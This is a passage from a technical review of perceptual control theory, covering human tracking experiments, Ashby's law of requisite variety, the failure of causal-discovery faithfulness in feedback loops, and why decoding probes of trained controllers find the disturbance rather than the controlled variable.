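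These R² values are squared correlations, so they don't reflect differences in level. The angle model tracked much better than either person at all widths. For R.M., the distance model improved slightly as the person got worse, but squaring the correlation removes the negative sign that would show this.

Marken improved both models. He made the distance model ignore errors within a band, assuming that people judge vertical distance less precisely when the columns are far apart. With four extra parameters to set the bands for the wider separations, the model matched human performance well. The angle model needed only one extra parameter, a fixed amount of random noise in its action equal to about 3% of the action's range. The two models then fitted overall accuracy equally well.

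To decide between the two models, Marken compared the simulated and human cursors moment by moment. The angle model matched the human cursor more closely for both participants, most clearly at large widths. As the columns moved apart, the human cursor wandered more widely around the target, and so did the angle model's. The distance model's cursor stayed a constant distance from the target because the model did not correct errors inside its band. The differences in fit gave t values of 3.37 for M.T. and 2.76 for R.M., each with four degrees of freedom, for two-sided p-values of about 0.03 and 0.05.

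Marken concluded that researchers can reject distance as the controlled variable in this task. His data count against the two distance models he tried. But for small errors, a person who controlled distance and responded more weakly in proportion to the width would behave almost exactly like one who controlled the angle. The argument for the angle is therefore one of simplicity, because the angle explains the decline without a separate assumption about how the response weakens.

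People may also control a variable other than distance or angle. They follow an unpredictable target with a noticeable delay but keep up with a regularly repeating one, and many researchers take this as evidence that the brain predicts the target's path. In *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020) propose a simpler explanation, that a moving target's velocity shifts its perceived position and the person controls the cursor's relation to that shifted position.

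### Is tracking too simple?

Other researchers have reproduced Powers's correlations. In a 2011 experiment by Marken and Horth, which Parker includes in his review, the correlation between cursor and handle was between 0 and 0.1, and the correlation between handle and disturbance was about −0.98. Researchers disagree mainly about what such results establish.

Mansell and Carey acknowledge the criticism that tracking a cursor may have little to do with everyday behaviour, but reply that the same approach has worked in more natural tasks. Marken built a model of a baseball fielder running to catch a fly ball. The model controlled two features of the ball's image on the retina, its sideways displacement and its velocity. The simulated fielder reached the right place without using any knowledge of physics or predicting where the ball would land. According to Mansell and Huddy, later studies filmed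 people intercepting baseballs, toy helicopters and basketballs they had thrown into the air themselves, and applied the same basic model. These studies compared the velocity of the image with other candidates for the controlled variable, such as its acceleration.

Research on catching balls is a good reply to the objection that the method works only with a stick and a screen. It gives less support to the wider claim that all behaviour is control, because catching a ball, like tracking, involves guiding movement by sight. Someone can accept control models of tracking and catching but doubt that the same kind of loop explains how people reason or make choices.

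### Can so few participants be enough?

The 13 studies in Parker's review had 53 participants in total, and 20 of them took part in a single experiment. In five studies, an author was the only participant. Parker also found that only three studies tested their models on new data.

Mansell and Huddy defend small samples by arguing that a theory of how an individual works should be tested on individuals. Comparing people with one another can even suggest the opposite of what is true of each person. Mansell and Huddy describe simulated agents that Powers designed to work harder whenever their reward fell, each with a different sensitivity to reward. Across the group, effort and reward were positively correlated, even though every agent responded to less reward with more effort.

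This defence is strong for the basic correlations because the effect is large, it appears within a single run, and a participant who knows the theory still cannot see the disturbance. Two participants are very few for claims about people in general, such as which variable they control in pursuit tracking, particularly if one of the two designed the study.

### Would any good tracker fit as well?

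Mansell and Huddy list 21 tracking experiments in which the correlation between a person's movements and those of a control model was 0.94 or higher, and often above 0.99. Correlations this high can occur simply because the person and the model both track the target well. If both follow a moving target with errors a tenth the size of the target's movements, their cursors will correlate at 0.99 even if the two sets of errors are completely unrelated.

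A better test uses conditions in which rival models should behave differently. Bourbon and Powers compared a control model with two open-loop models, which turn the target's movement directly into an action without checking the result. In Parker's account, all three models could follow the target when it moved regularly. When its speed became unpredictable, one of the open-loop models failed. When the experimenters also disturbed the cursor, the other failed too, because neither opposed the disturbance. The control model and the human participants coped with all three conditions.

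Marken and Powers occasionally reversed the effect of the handle on the cursor during a run. For about half a second after each reversal, participants drove the cursor away from the target before correcting themselves. According to the researchers' open-loop analysis, the cursor should still have been closely related to the target during these lapses if the target's movement directly caused the hand's movement. The cursor correlated at 0.91 with the target and slightly more closely, at 0.95, with the control model's cursor. The model reproduced some of the participants' mistakes, which is better evidence for it than reproducing successful tracking.

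These comparisons make it hard to argue that people track without feedback. But engineers have used feedback models of human tracking since at least the 1960s, so outperforming an open-loop model is weak evidence for perceptual control theory in particular. Distinguishing one feedback model from another requires finer comparisons, like Marken's between distance and angle.

The largest study in the review was Parker's own experiment with 20 volunteers. Parker and his colleagues fitted a control model to each person's first 15 runs and then used it to simulate that person's later runs with new targets. The simulated cursor differed from the real one by an average of 2.05% of the target's range on the same day and 1.82% at least a week later. Models fitted to the other 19 people did almost as well, with average errors of 2.11% and 1.91%. The advantage of a person's own model was statistically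 significant (p = 0.027) but less than a tenth of a percentage point.

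## Is the missing information destroyed or only hard to see?

The temperature of a well-regulated room at any given moment is a very poor guide to the weather outside. The thermostat measures only that temperature, yet the heating offsets the weather almost exactly. It can do so because an integrating controller acts on the whole history of the temperature, and the disturbance can be inferred from that history but not from the latest reading.

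### Recovering the disturbance from past errors

With temperatures again measured from the thermostat setting, do/dt = −k × p, so the action at time t is its starting value minus k times the running total of p. Since d = p − o,

d(t) = p(t) + k∫p dt − o(0),

where the integral runs from the start of the record to time t. Anyone who knows k and has a complete record of p can calculate every change in d. Only the constant o(0), the action when the record began, remains unknown.

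Suppose someone opens a window in the house with k = 2.6 per hour, lowering d by three degrees for the rest of the day. In this simplified house, the room cools by three degrees at once, and the heating then brings it back. After an hour the room is 0.2 degrees too cold, and after two hours less than 0.02. A visitor who reads the thermometer then sees nothing unusual. But the temperature record contains a dip with an area of 1.15 degree-hours, and multiplying that area by 2.6 recovers the three degrees. The controller sets the extra heating by the same calculation, so the heating also records the open window.

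An outside observer can easily get the sum wrong. If the observer's own thermometer reads a tenth of a degree too high, the running total gains a false 0.1 degree-hours every hour, and after a day the estimate of d is off by more than six degrees. The same fault in the thermostat's sensor would do little harm, because the room would settle a tenth of a degree below the setting and stay there. Kennaway makes a similar point about controllers that calculate their action from measured disturbances. In his example where the accumulation happens in the environment, a steady error in measuring d₁ would push the controlled variable further off target the longer the error lasted.

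### Does perception contain information about the disturbance?

Perceptual control theorists argued about this in the early 1990s on CSGnet, the Control Systems Group's mailing list. Greg Williams had suggested that a person in a tracking experiment only needs to see the cursor leaving the target and respond to that. Powers (1993) replied in *Devil's Advocate* that a cursor drifting right might mean that the disturbance had started pushing harder than the hand, or that the hand had started pushing less than the disturbance. In his view, the cursor's position and velocity don't contain the information needed to tell which.

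He supported this with two experiments. In the first, the screen showed the size of the disturbance but hid the cursor, and participants had to place the handle where it would cancel the disturbance. Even after much practice, their error stayed about ten times larger than when they could see the cursor but not the disturbance. In the second, which Powers had only imagined in 1979 but now reported having done, the screen showed both. In most cases the extra information made no measurable difference, and when participants tried to use it, their tracking became much worse. He concluded that people make no use of information about the disturbance, but he didn't report how many participants he tested.

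These results are good evidence that people neither need nor benefit from a display of the disturbance, but they don't settle whether the cursor's movements contain information about it. In the same message, Powers describes the tracker as someone who moves the handle at a speed proportional to the cursor's distance from its intended position. For such a person the handle's velocity is −k × p, and the rate of change of d is the cursor's velocity plus k × p. An observer who knows k can therefore calculate exactly how fast the disturbance is changing, and in which direction, from the cursor's position and velocity. Real people respond with a delay and some randomness, so the estimate would be rougher for them. Powers is right that the question has no answer if the observer doesn't know k.

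Taylor (1992), in *Re: Info theory*, defended information theory as a foundation for perceptual control theory. He didn't expect it to give different predictions from Powers's models, but hoped to derive consequences of the loop's structure that weren't obvious from simulations. He also objected to treating information as something a signal carries and an outsider could observe, because on his account the amount of information in a signal depends on what its receiver already expects. Marken wrote to Allan Randall in March 1993 that information theory contributes "zilch" to the understanding of living control systems (*CSG 9303*, 1993). He said he would change his mind when he saw it improve a model of purposive behaviour.

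Taylor's point about the receiver explains much of the disagreement. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and one bit is enough to halve the range of possibilities. For two normally distributed signals with correlation ρ, it is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits. At a control ratio of 10, the present p gives 0.007 bits about the present d, and the present action gives 3.3 bits. Someone who has both p and o can find d exactly by subtraction. So perception contains information about the disturbance for a receiver that also has the action, or k and a record of the past, but almost none for a receiver that has only the latest reading.

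### The law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, had treated regulation as a problem of information decades earlier. His law of requisite variety limits how far a regulator can reduce the number of possible outcomes. Suppose that, for any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. A regulator with three responses can then bring at most three disturbances to the same outcome, one for each response. With twelve possible disturbances, at least four outcomes must remain. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

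The law also has a form for uncertainty, which Ashby's contemporary Claude Shannon had shown how to measure in bits:

uncertainty in p ≥ uncertainty in d − information that o gives about d.

The control loop meets the condition of Ashby's law because, if o is fixed, each value of d gives a different p. To cut the standard deviation of p to a tenth of d's, the action must therefore carry at least log₂10, or about 3.3, bits of information about the disturbance. With normally distributed signals, the perfect integrating controller's action carries exactly that much, since p and o at the same moment are independent. This calculation combines the law with the loop equations and isn't in Ashby's book.

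So the action must contain information about the disturbance, while the controlled variable should contain as little as possible. Ashby stressed the latter point in a passage reproduced in *Cybernetics Regulation In Biological Systems Selection 7* (2019), where he describes the regulator's essential function as blocking the passage of variety, and hence of information, from the disturbance to the variable that matters. In his example, a buyer tests two water-baths for a day against similar disturbances and compares their temperature records. The better bath has the flatter record, and a flat record shows nothing of the cold flasks and draughts that disturbed the bath.

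Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, distinguishes two ways for information about a disturbance to reach the regulator. A mouse that runs to its hole when a cat approaches is reacting to the threat before any harm occurs. A thermostat on a water-bath cannot react to someone approaching with a cold flask, because it gets no information until the water starts to cool. Similarly, people at high altitude grow more red blood cells in response to a lack of oxygen in their tissues, whatever its cause. Ashby adds that this information "must pass if the regulator R is to play any useful part whatever".

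*Ashby Ch 12* explains that the more successfully a regulator like the thermostat, which Ashby calls error-controlled, holds the variable constant, the more it blocks the channel through which it learns about the disturbance. Such a regulator cannot be perfect, because if the controlled variable never moved, the regulator would have nothing to respond to. Against a changing disturbance it always leaves some error, though a high gain lets it act on a very small one. The sensor limits how small that error can be. Kennaway notes that control cannot be more accurate than the system's measurement of the controlled variable.

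### The internal model principle

Ashby's law sets a lower limit on how much information the action needs. The internal model principle, which the control engineers Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the mid-1970s, concerns the controller's structure. It covers disturbances that a linear equation can generate, such as constants, which satisfy "the rate of change is zero." If a controller eventually brings the error to zero for every disturbance the equation generates, and still does so after small changes in the system's other parameters, it must act on the error through a part that can itself generate the same kinds of signal.

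For constant disturbances, that part is an integrator, whose output stays constant when its input is zero. This is why the integrating controller brought the room exactly to its setting and the proportional one did not. One integrator isn't enough for a disturbance that keeps rising. If d climbs steadily by 1.3 degrees an hour, the heating has to fall at the same rate, and with k = 2.6 per hour it does so only while the room is half a degree too warm. Removing that error requires a second integrator. Removing the house's daily one-degree swing entirely would require a part that oscillates with a 24-hour period.

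An accumulating environment doesn't always make up for a missing integrator in the controller. In Kennaway's fourth example, a constant d₁ (like a steady hill under cruise control) leaves a constant error of −d₁/k, because the proportional controller keeps acting only while an error remains.

The principle doesn't contradict perceptual control theory, though the word "model" makes it sound as if it does. Kennaway writes that control doesn't require sensing or modelling anything besides the controlled variable, but he is talking about good control, which a high-gain proportional controller can provide without an internal model. The principle applies to controllers that remove the error completely and go on doing so when the system changes slightly. The model it requires can also be very simple. An integrator "models" constant disturbances only in the sense that it can hold any constant value,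 and it contains nothing about windows or weather. Once the room has settled, though, the integrator's value is −d (measured from the setting), so the controller does hold the size of the disturbance.

### Can better statistics find the relation?

All this assumes that an observer knows the loop's equation. Someone who has only recordings might hope to find the relation with more data, or with a statistic that also detects nonlinear relations. Kennaway uses the capacitor to show when this fails. If the voltage follows a sine wave, a plot of voltage against current is an ellipse. The correlation is zero, but the mutual information is large, because each voltage occurs with at most two currents.

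He then let the voltage vary smoothly at random, so that values more than one unit of time apart were unrelated. The plot became a tangle of curves. When he took readings more than one unit apart, the curves gave way to a shapeless cloud of points. Each reading was then almost independent of the others, so mutual information disappeared along with correlation. Recording for longer at that rate only adds points to the cloud.

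Faster sampling reveals the relation between voltage and current only if the analyst uses the order of the readings. Kennaway's random voltage and the current are both normally distributed. For such signals, zero correlation means independence, so a voltage and a current read at the same instant have no mutual information at any sampling rate. The relation appears when the analyst compares the current with the change between successive voltage readings.

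A control loop allows the same comparison. Over a short interval, the integrating controller's action changes by −k × p times the length of the interval, so a fast recording of both signals reveals the controller's equation. If Kennaway's loop were read only once every two seconds, the equation would not be visible, and an observer could no longer add up the history of p to recover d. Very fast sampling also has a limit, because neighbouring readings are nearly identical. Each of Kennaway's runs contains a million time steps, but the chance correlations between his random signals are as large as those between series of only about 1,900 independent values.

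Even perfect data on the capacitor would not determine the direction of causation. Some laboratory power supplies can set the current instead of the voltage. The equation is the same, but the current then causes the voltage.

### Measuring the disturbance

Another suggestion is to measure the disturbance too. Since p = o + d, the sum of the action and the disturbance correlates perfectly with the controlled variable. In practice, d includes every outside influence, and nobody can measure them all. In his third example, Kennaway kept the integrating loop but split the disturbance into a measurable part, d₀, and an unmeasurable part with a tenth of the total variance. The correlation between o + d₀ and p was 0.132.

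Leaving a small part of the disturbance unmeasured weakens the correlation so much because the controlled variable, p, varies even less than that part does. In this run p had a standard deviation of 0.046, and the unmeasured part had one of 0.318. The sum o + d₀ equals p minus the unmeasured part, so most of its variation comes from the unmeasured part. For the sum's correlation with p to reach even 0.7, the unmeasured part would have to shrink to about 0.2% of the disturbance's variance, or less with a better controller.

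The measurements are still useful, however. The measured disturbance correlated at −0.947 with the action, which would help an experimenter identify how the system opposes it. The sum o + d₀ correlated at −0.990 with the unmeasured part of the disturbance. An experimenter who used this sum to reconstruct the controlled variable would therefore have reconstructed the unmeasured disturbance instead, with its sign reversed.

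### Speeding up the disturbance

A disturbance too fast for the controller makes the controlled variable move. In his fifth example, Kennaway lowered the gain to 1 per second, so the loop took about a second to respond, and made the outside signals vary on a scale of a tenth of a second. The correlations changed completely but still didn't match the causal connections. In the basic loop, the action and the controlled variable remained uncorrelated, as they must whenever one is the integral of the other. In the versions with a moving reference or a partly unmeasured disturbance, the action correlated with nothing. In the version with a proportional controller, d₁ correlated with nothing.

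Fast disturbances, like the jagged one earlier, restore the correlation between p and d because control has largely failed. The experimenter can then see the variable move, but this movement is no evidence that the system controls it. Disturbances of intermediate speed produce a mixture of the two patterns. Kennaway expects the correlations to be merely confusing where one controller sets the reference of another, faster one.

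### Causal discovery and the faithfulness assumption

Causal discovery methods try to infer from observational data which variables affect which. They usually produce a graph with arrows from causes to effects and no closed loops. Two assumptions link the graph to the data. The causal Markov condition is roughly that variables with no causal connection are independent. Faithfulness is the converse assumption that variables are independent, with or without holding others fixed, only where the Markov condition implies it for the graph. Kennaway sums up faithfulness as "no causation without correlation".

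Everyone in this debate agrees that faithfulness can fail. Weinberger describes someone whose exercise burns calories but also makes him eat more, so the two effects on his net calories cancel. The standard defence of assuming faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence, because the strengths of the effects would have to balance exactly.

Kennaway argues that this defence doesn't apply to control systems. A control loop produces the balance itself, by changing its action until the disturbance has little effect. The correlations stay low even with a different gain or more data. For example, the correlation between the integrating controller's action and the controlled variable is zero for every value of k.

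In the ideal case, a standard discovery algorithm called PC has the exact values of o, p and d from his first example at well-separated moments. PC starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any pair it finds independent. It therefore removes the link between o and p, which is the controller's own connection to the room. It keeps the link between o and d and, with enough data to distinguish 0.043 from zero, the link between p and d. PC then applies a rule for causes that meet at a common effect. Because o and p are independent but become dependent once d is held fixed, it draws arrows from both of them to d, which in the heated house would mean that the furnace and the room temperature cause the weather.

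A shorter record might help the analyst, because 0.043 would then be indistinguishable from zero. The controlled variable would appear independent of o and of d individually, yet perfectly correlated with o once d is held fixed. No graph without loops fits that pattern, so a careful analyst could see that something was wrong. With more data, the analyst loses this warning and finds a wrong graph that fits. Kennaway doesn't work through PC's steps, but he reaches the same general conclusion, that the data from his examples are faithful to some causal graph but never to the real one.

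Weinberger shows that faithfulness still fails in a self-regulating system when its loop is unrolled in time, with a separate variable for each moment so that arrows run only forwards. This counts against a 2021 proposal by Boone, which Weinberger discusses, that self-regulating systems violate the ban on loops rather than faithfulness.

### Replies from defenders of causal discovery

Jiji Zhang and Peter Spirtes argued in 2008 that researchers can test part of the faithfulness assumption. They call a failure detectable if no graph is faithful to the data, and undetectable if a false graph is faithful to the data. According to Weinberger, they treat a thermostat as a detectable case. Turning on the furnace affects the temperature at the next moment, which affects what happens after that, but after many steps the temperature no longer depends on whether the furnace came on at the start. The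 influence dies out along the chain without anything cancelling it.

Zhang and Spirtes concede that faithfulness sometimes fails and that some failures leave no trace in the data. To make the other failures testable, they still have to assume a weaker condition on sets of three variables that are all directly linked. Kennaway checked this condition in his second example, where the controlled variable, the error and the action form such a set. The condition requires twelve correlations to be nonzero, but six were zero. He also notes that Zhang and Spirtes consider only graphs without loops. Weinberger also objects that the thermostat in their model doesn't respond to the temperature. It influences the furnace at every step, but nothing influences it, so the model leaves out the feedback that makes a thermostat work.

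Weinberger himself concedes much more, accepting that violations of faithfulness by self-regulating systems are widespread and that the argument from coincidence doesn't apply to them. But he denies that they do any harm, provided that researchers use each model at its own timescale. His example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning balls that swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its steam supply. A brief extra load slows the engine at first, but a hundred time steps later its speed no longer depends on that load. In his view, the load isn't a cause of the engine's long-run speed, so a long-run model that omits the connection is correct. A second model, for short timescales, includes it.

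This answer works well for brief disturbances to a system that then has time to settle. It also fits the capacitor example, where fast readings preserve a relation that slow ones lose. It is less helpful when the disturbance never stops, as in Kennaway's simulations, because the controller is always responding and the system never reaches the settled state that the long-run model describes. Researchers also need to know the right timescale before they begin. Kennaway cites one discovery method whose developers recommend sampling more slowly than any transient effect, which would discard the only readings that could reveal the loop. And a long-run model that correctly omits the load's effect on speed does not show that anything is controlling the speed.

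*When Dependence Disappears* (2026) describes another way for faithfulness to fail. In many nonlinear systems, one variable's effect on another changes with the state of the whole system, and may even change sign. In the paper's toy example, the relation between predator numbers and prey growth has one sign while the prey are collapsing and the opposite sign while they recover. If the system spends equal time in each phase, the two effects average out without any finely balanced constants, and the data show almost no relation. According to the paper, exact independence is rare and most such systems show a very weak dependence, but the two often can't be told apart in a finite sample.

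This mechanism cannot explain Kennaway's results, since his loops are linear and every effect in them has the same sign and strength throughout. *When Dependence Disappears* also recommends a remedy, which is more relevant to control. It reconstructs a system's state from the past values of a single variable, using a theorem that Floris Takens published in 1981. If similar stretches of one variable's history reliably go with similar values of another, the two probably belong to the same causal system. Recovering d from the history of p also uses past values to supply information missing from the present one. But Takens's theorem, in its basic form, applies to deterministic systems without outside interference, and the disturbance in Kennaway's loops is random and external. According to the paper, the method can also fail when the data are noisy or the record is short.

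## What does a decoding probe find inside a trained controller?

Researchers can record every activation inside a trained controller, so they don't have to rely on its behaviour alone. A decoding probe can still miss the controlled variable, p, and find the disturbance instead, even if one of the activations follows p. This is because R² depends on how much the probed variable varies, and p varies as little during recording as at any other time.

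The R² values below are calculated from the loop equations and simple assumptions about how a network encodes its signals, except those attributed to a named source.

### Missing the controlled variable

Suppose that one activation, h, equals the controlled variable plus reading noise:

h = p + n,

where n is independent of p and has a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise affects only the recording. If it came in through the sensor, the controller would respond to it and p itself would change.

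Kennaway's first simulation supplies the other numbers. The standard deviation of p is 1 without control and 0.043 with it. The best linear probe multiplies h by

w = var(p) / [var(p) + var(n)],

and its R² is the same fraction. Without control, R² is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. With control, the variance of p is 0.043², or 0.00185, so R² is 0.00185/(0.00185 + 0.01), or 0.16. The encoding is the same in both cases, since a given change in p changes the activation by the same amount. Only the range of p is different.

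A researcher could also fit the probe without control and test it with control. The probe's weight is then 0.99, so its error is almost entirely 0.99 times the noise, and its mean squared error is 0.0098. That is 5.3 times the variance of p under control, so R² is 1 − 5.3, or −4.3. Yet the probe's typical error is about 0.1 in both conditions. If one unit stands for 10°F, that error is about one degree, which is small when the room temperature swings by ten degrees but large when the thermostat keeps those swings below half a degree.

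The probe fitted under control makes smaller errors, typically 0.04, but only because its predictions stay close to the average. Always predicting the average would give errors of 0.043. If the heating failed and the temperature swung freely, this probe would register only 16% of each change, and its R² would be 0.29. The probe that scored −4.3 would remain accurate to within a degree.

| Control ratio | Standard deviation of p | R², probe fitted with control | R², probe fitted without control |
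|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 23.2 | 0.043 | 0.16 | −4.3 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −97 |

All the scores in the table come from tests in which the network was controlling p. They fall as control improves, so the networks that control p best would seem to represent it worst.

Engineers face a related problem when building controllers that must infer a system's state from complex observations. *Learning the Linear Quadratic Regulator from Nonlinear Observations* (2020) first trains a decoder on data collected while random inputs drive the system. That decoder is guaranteed to be accurate only on such data, not on the path the system follows under a near-optimal controller, so the method trains new decoders along that path. It does this because the first decoder's errors may grow there, whereas in the calculation above R² collapses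 even though the decoder's errors don't grow.

### Finding the disturbance instead

Suppose another activation carries the action, o, with the same reading noise. Under control, the variance of o is 0.998 and its covariance with the disturbance is −0.998. A probe that predicts d from this activation therefore has an R² of 0.998²/(0.998 + 0.01), or 0.99. The same activation is useless for predicting p, because an integrating controller's action is uncorrelated with the controlled variable.

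| Recorded activation | R² for the controlled variable | R² for the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| p plus noise | 0.16 | 0.0003 |
| o plus noise | 0 | 0.99 |

A researcher who probed this controller for a list of candidate variables would rank the disturbance first and the controlled variable far below it. In the heated house, the researcher would conclude that the network represents the weather, although its only sensor is indoors. A probe can also succeed when its target is only part of the disturbance. In Kennaway's third example, the measurable part of the disturbance correlated at −0.947 with the action, so a probe would recover that part from the noisy action signal with an R² of 0.89.

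Probes of language models can also pick up an output signal. In *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained linear probes to predict how badly a model would do on each word. In the small language model GPT-2, the probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.549 with the model's loss. The correlation fell to 0.282 when Carmichael held constant the model's confidence in its top choice and the overall size of the activations. Across 13 models, these controls removed an average of 57.7% of the raw signal.

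In a control loop, a similar correction turns a probe for the disturbance into a probe for the controlled variable. If the researcher fits a straight line from the action to the disturbance and subtracts its predictions from d, the remainder is d + o, which is p. The controlled variable is therefore as hard to detect with the corrected probe as with a direct one.

### Does the action signal represent the disturbance?

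The answer depends on what counts as a representation. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses a pragmatic standard from neuroscience, under which a pattern of activity represents something if researchers can reliably decode that thing from it and if changing the pattern changes the system's behaviour in the expected way.

The action signal seems to pass both tests. A probe decodes the disturbance from it almost perfectly, and lowering the signal inside the network reduces the heating, as a warmer day would. The internal model principle also supports this, since the integrator in a settled loop holds the size of the disturbance with its sign reversed.

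But the decoding is reliable only while the action keeps the same effect on the room. If someone installs a heater twice as powerful, the network soon settles on half as much action for the same weather, and the old probe's R² for the disturbance falls from 0.99 to 0.73. Neither the network's weights nor the weather has changed. A signal from an outdoor thermometer wouldn't depend on the heater. Powers's participants showed the same dependence as the network when he changed the stick's effect on the cursor.

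The signal also combines everything disturbing the room, so it is reasonable to call it an implicit estimate of the total disturbance. Whether it is a representation depends partly on how one defines the word. But it would be factually wrong to conclude from the probe's score that the network has a sensor for the disturbance, or that the disturbance is the variable it controls.

### When the controlled variable stays visible

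The missed-variable result depends on reading noise. Without noise, if an activation equals exactly one thousandth of p, a probe with a weight of 1,000 recovers p perfectly. Its R² is 1 whether p varies by ten degrees or by a millionth of a degree, because R² doesn't depend on scale. A neural network running on a computer is usually deterministic, and a researcher can copy its activations exactly, so if a probe still misses the controlled variable, something other than reading noise must be hiding it.

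Interference from other variables can do this. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. If an activation equals p + 0.1 × o, the action acts like noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and R² under control is again 0.16. A probe can subtract the interference if another activation carries o cleanly. But if there are more independent variables than activations, no linear probe can remove all of it.

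Rounding also affects what a probe can find. Near 65, bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format for neural networks, can only represent numbers in steps of 0.5. If a room's temperature stayed within a few hundredths of a degree of 65°F, an activation that stored it would never change. The steps are much smaller near zero, so an activation that stored the error would keep nearly all of the variation.

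A penalty on large weights works against small signals directly. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give the weight that ridge regression assigns to each direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of activations. If the directions are uncorrelated with one another, the weight is

w = cov(z, f) / [var(z) + λ/n],

where z is the activation along the direction, f is the variable to predict, n is the number of samples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose z equals p exactly and λ/n is 0.01. The correct weight is 1. Without control, the probe's weight is 0.99 and its R² is above 0.999. Under control, the weight shrinks to 0.16 and R² to 0.29. The predictions still correlate perfectly with p but are much too small, so a researcher who reported the correlation as well as R² would notice the signal.

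Some researchers discard the directions with the least variance before they fit a probe. In a network whose only activations were p and o, p would account for 0.19% of the total variance under control. Keeping just enough directions to cover 99% of the variance would therefore keep the action, o, and drop the controlled variable, p.

Small samples have a similar effect. Suppose one of a layer's 256 activations equals p and the others vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. With only 128 independent samples, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and standard least-squares software returns the smallest weights. On average, it gives p's activation half the correct weight without control and about 0.2% of it with control.

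The result also depends on the type of controller. In the proportional heater with a gain of 9 and a fixed setting, the action's standard deviation is nine tenths of the disturbance's, and the action moves exactly in step with both p and d. A probe that reads the action with noise of 0.1 therefore recovers each of them with an R² of 0.99. The probe detects the controlled variable, but its scores can't show which of the two the network controls.

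### Low-variance directions in real networks

The controlled variable may occupy a direction with very little variance, and dropping the penalty lets the probe use such directions freely. But the probe can then also give large weights to irrelevant directions, as the experiments of Emneby and colleagues show. In any finite sample, a direction unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it by chance. Ordinary least squares divides this covariance by the direction's variance, so the less an irrelevant direction varies, the larger its weight tends to be.

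They tested this on Llama-2-7B, an open language model, using the birth years of 8,000 people. The birth years had a variance of 1. An ordinary least-squares probe had a mean squared error of 0.067 on the data used to fit it, compared with 0.251 for a ridge probe. Then, for each probe, they copied the activation's component along the probe's direction from one person's prompt to another person's. With the ridge direction, the model's predicted decade moved towards the first person's, and the error relative to that person's decade fell from 13.7 to 7.1. With the least-squares direction, the error stayed at 13.7.

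Testing the probes on new data would have revealed the problem in that experiment. When the researchers fitted the probes on 80% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's barely changed.

Their other experiment is more troubling because testing on new data did not expose the problem. They used a small network trained to predict symbols from a source with three hidden states. An ideal predictor keeps track of how probable each state is, and a least-squares probe recovered those probabilities almost perfectly from the network's activations. It also beat the ridge probe on held-out sequences. But changing the activations along the least-squares directions hardly affected the network's predictions. A single direction, along which the activations had a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, accounted for 91.5% of the probe's squared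 weight.

Even when a noiseless activation lets a probe decode p perfectly, the score doesn't show that the controller uses the direction the probe found. The penalty that suppresses misleading directions can also suppress the right one. In the Llama experiment the best penalty was 10,000, so λ/n was 1.25. At that setting, a direction that carried p with a variance of 0.00185 on the same scale would get about 0.15% of its correct weight. Emneby and colleagues don't assume that networks use high-variance directions, and a good controller is a clear case where an important direction may have low variance. They recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on interventions rather than by decoding accuracy.

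Other results confirm that variance is a poor guide to importance. Lampinen and colleagues describe a network that learned to classify its inputs by two features, one easy and one hard. It computed both reliably and used them in the same way at its output, but in the layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. In Llama, the direction with the most variance had about 6,700 times the variance of the best ridge direction, which put little weight on it.

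Neuroscientists who use neural networks to control the activity of real neurons have reported a related failure. Some models predict a neuron's response to natural images very well, but the images they generate to drive that neuron have little effect. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the same property of regression. Fine visual detail varies little across natural images, so the data constrain the weights on that detail poorly, and errors in those weights hardly affect predictions. But these errors matter a great deal when someone uses the weights to design a new image.

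### Controlled variable or error?

When the reference r is fixed, no linear probe can separate the controlled variable p from the error e. Since e = r − p, reversing the signs of the weights in a probe for p and adjusting its constant gives a probe for e. The two probes miss by the same amount on every sample, and p and e have the same variance, so the two R² values are identical. R² is also the same for any other quantity that is a straight-line function of p, such as the temperature in Celsius.

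The choice of label affects what a researcher would conclude. A network that holds the room's temperature could use it for several purposes, while a network that holds only the difference from the setting could not output the temperature. While the reference is fixed, each variable determines the other exactly, so even a more powerful probe can't distinguish them. Changing the reference removes this exact relationship, but a probe may then decode p from a copy of r.

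### What earlier work on probes warned about

Researchers have discussed the limits of probes mostly in work on language. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang pointed out that a probe's accuracy reflects both what a network encodes and what the probe can learn. They proposed control tasks, in which the probe has to learn random labels. If a probe does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones, its accuracy is poor evidence of what the network encodes.

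Control tasks would not catch either error in a controller. A linear probe would score close to zero on random labels and 0.99 on the disturbance, so the disturbance would easily pass the check. The controlled variable's low score does not depend on how much the probe can learn.

According to Belinkov's survey, as summarized in *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026), probe results are also hard to compare between tasks, depend on the design of the probe and the dataset, and establish correlation rather than causation. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) draws from the same survey the point that a failed probe shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the place where the researcher looked. For a controller, that conclusion is also limited to the range of values that occurred during recording.

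More recent experiments have focused on the gap between what a probe can decode and what a network uses. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of probe to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from 32 language models. They also measured how often each model preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. The probes' scores explained at most about 5% of the differences between models in this preference, and none of the relationships was statistically significant across the full set of tests.

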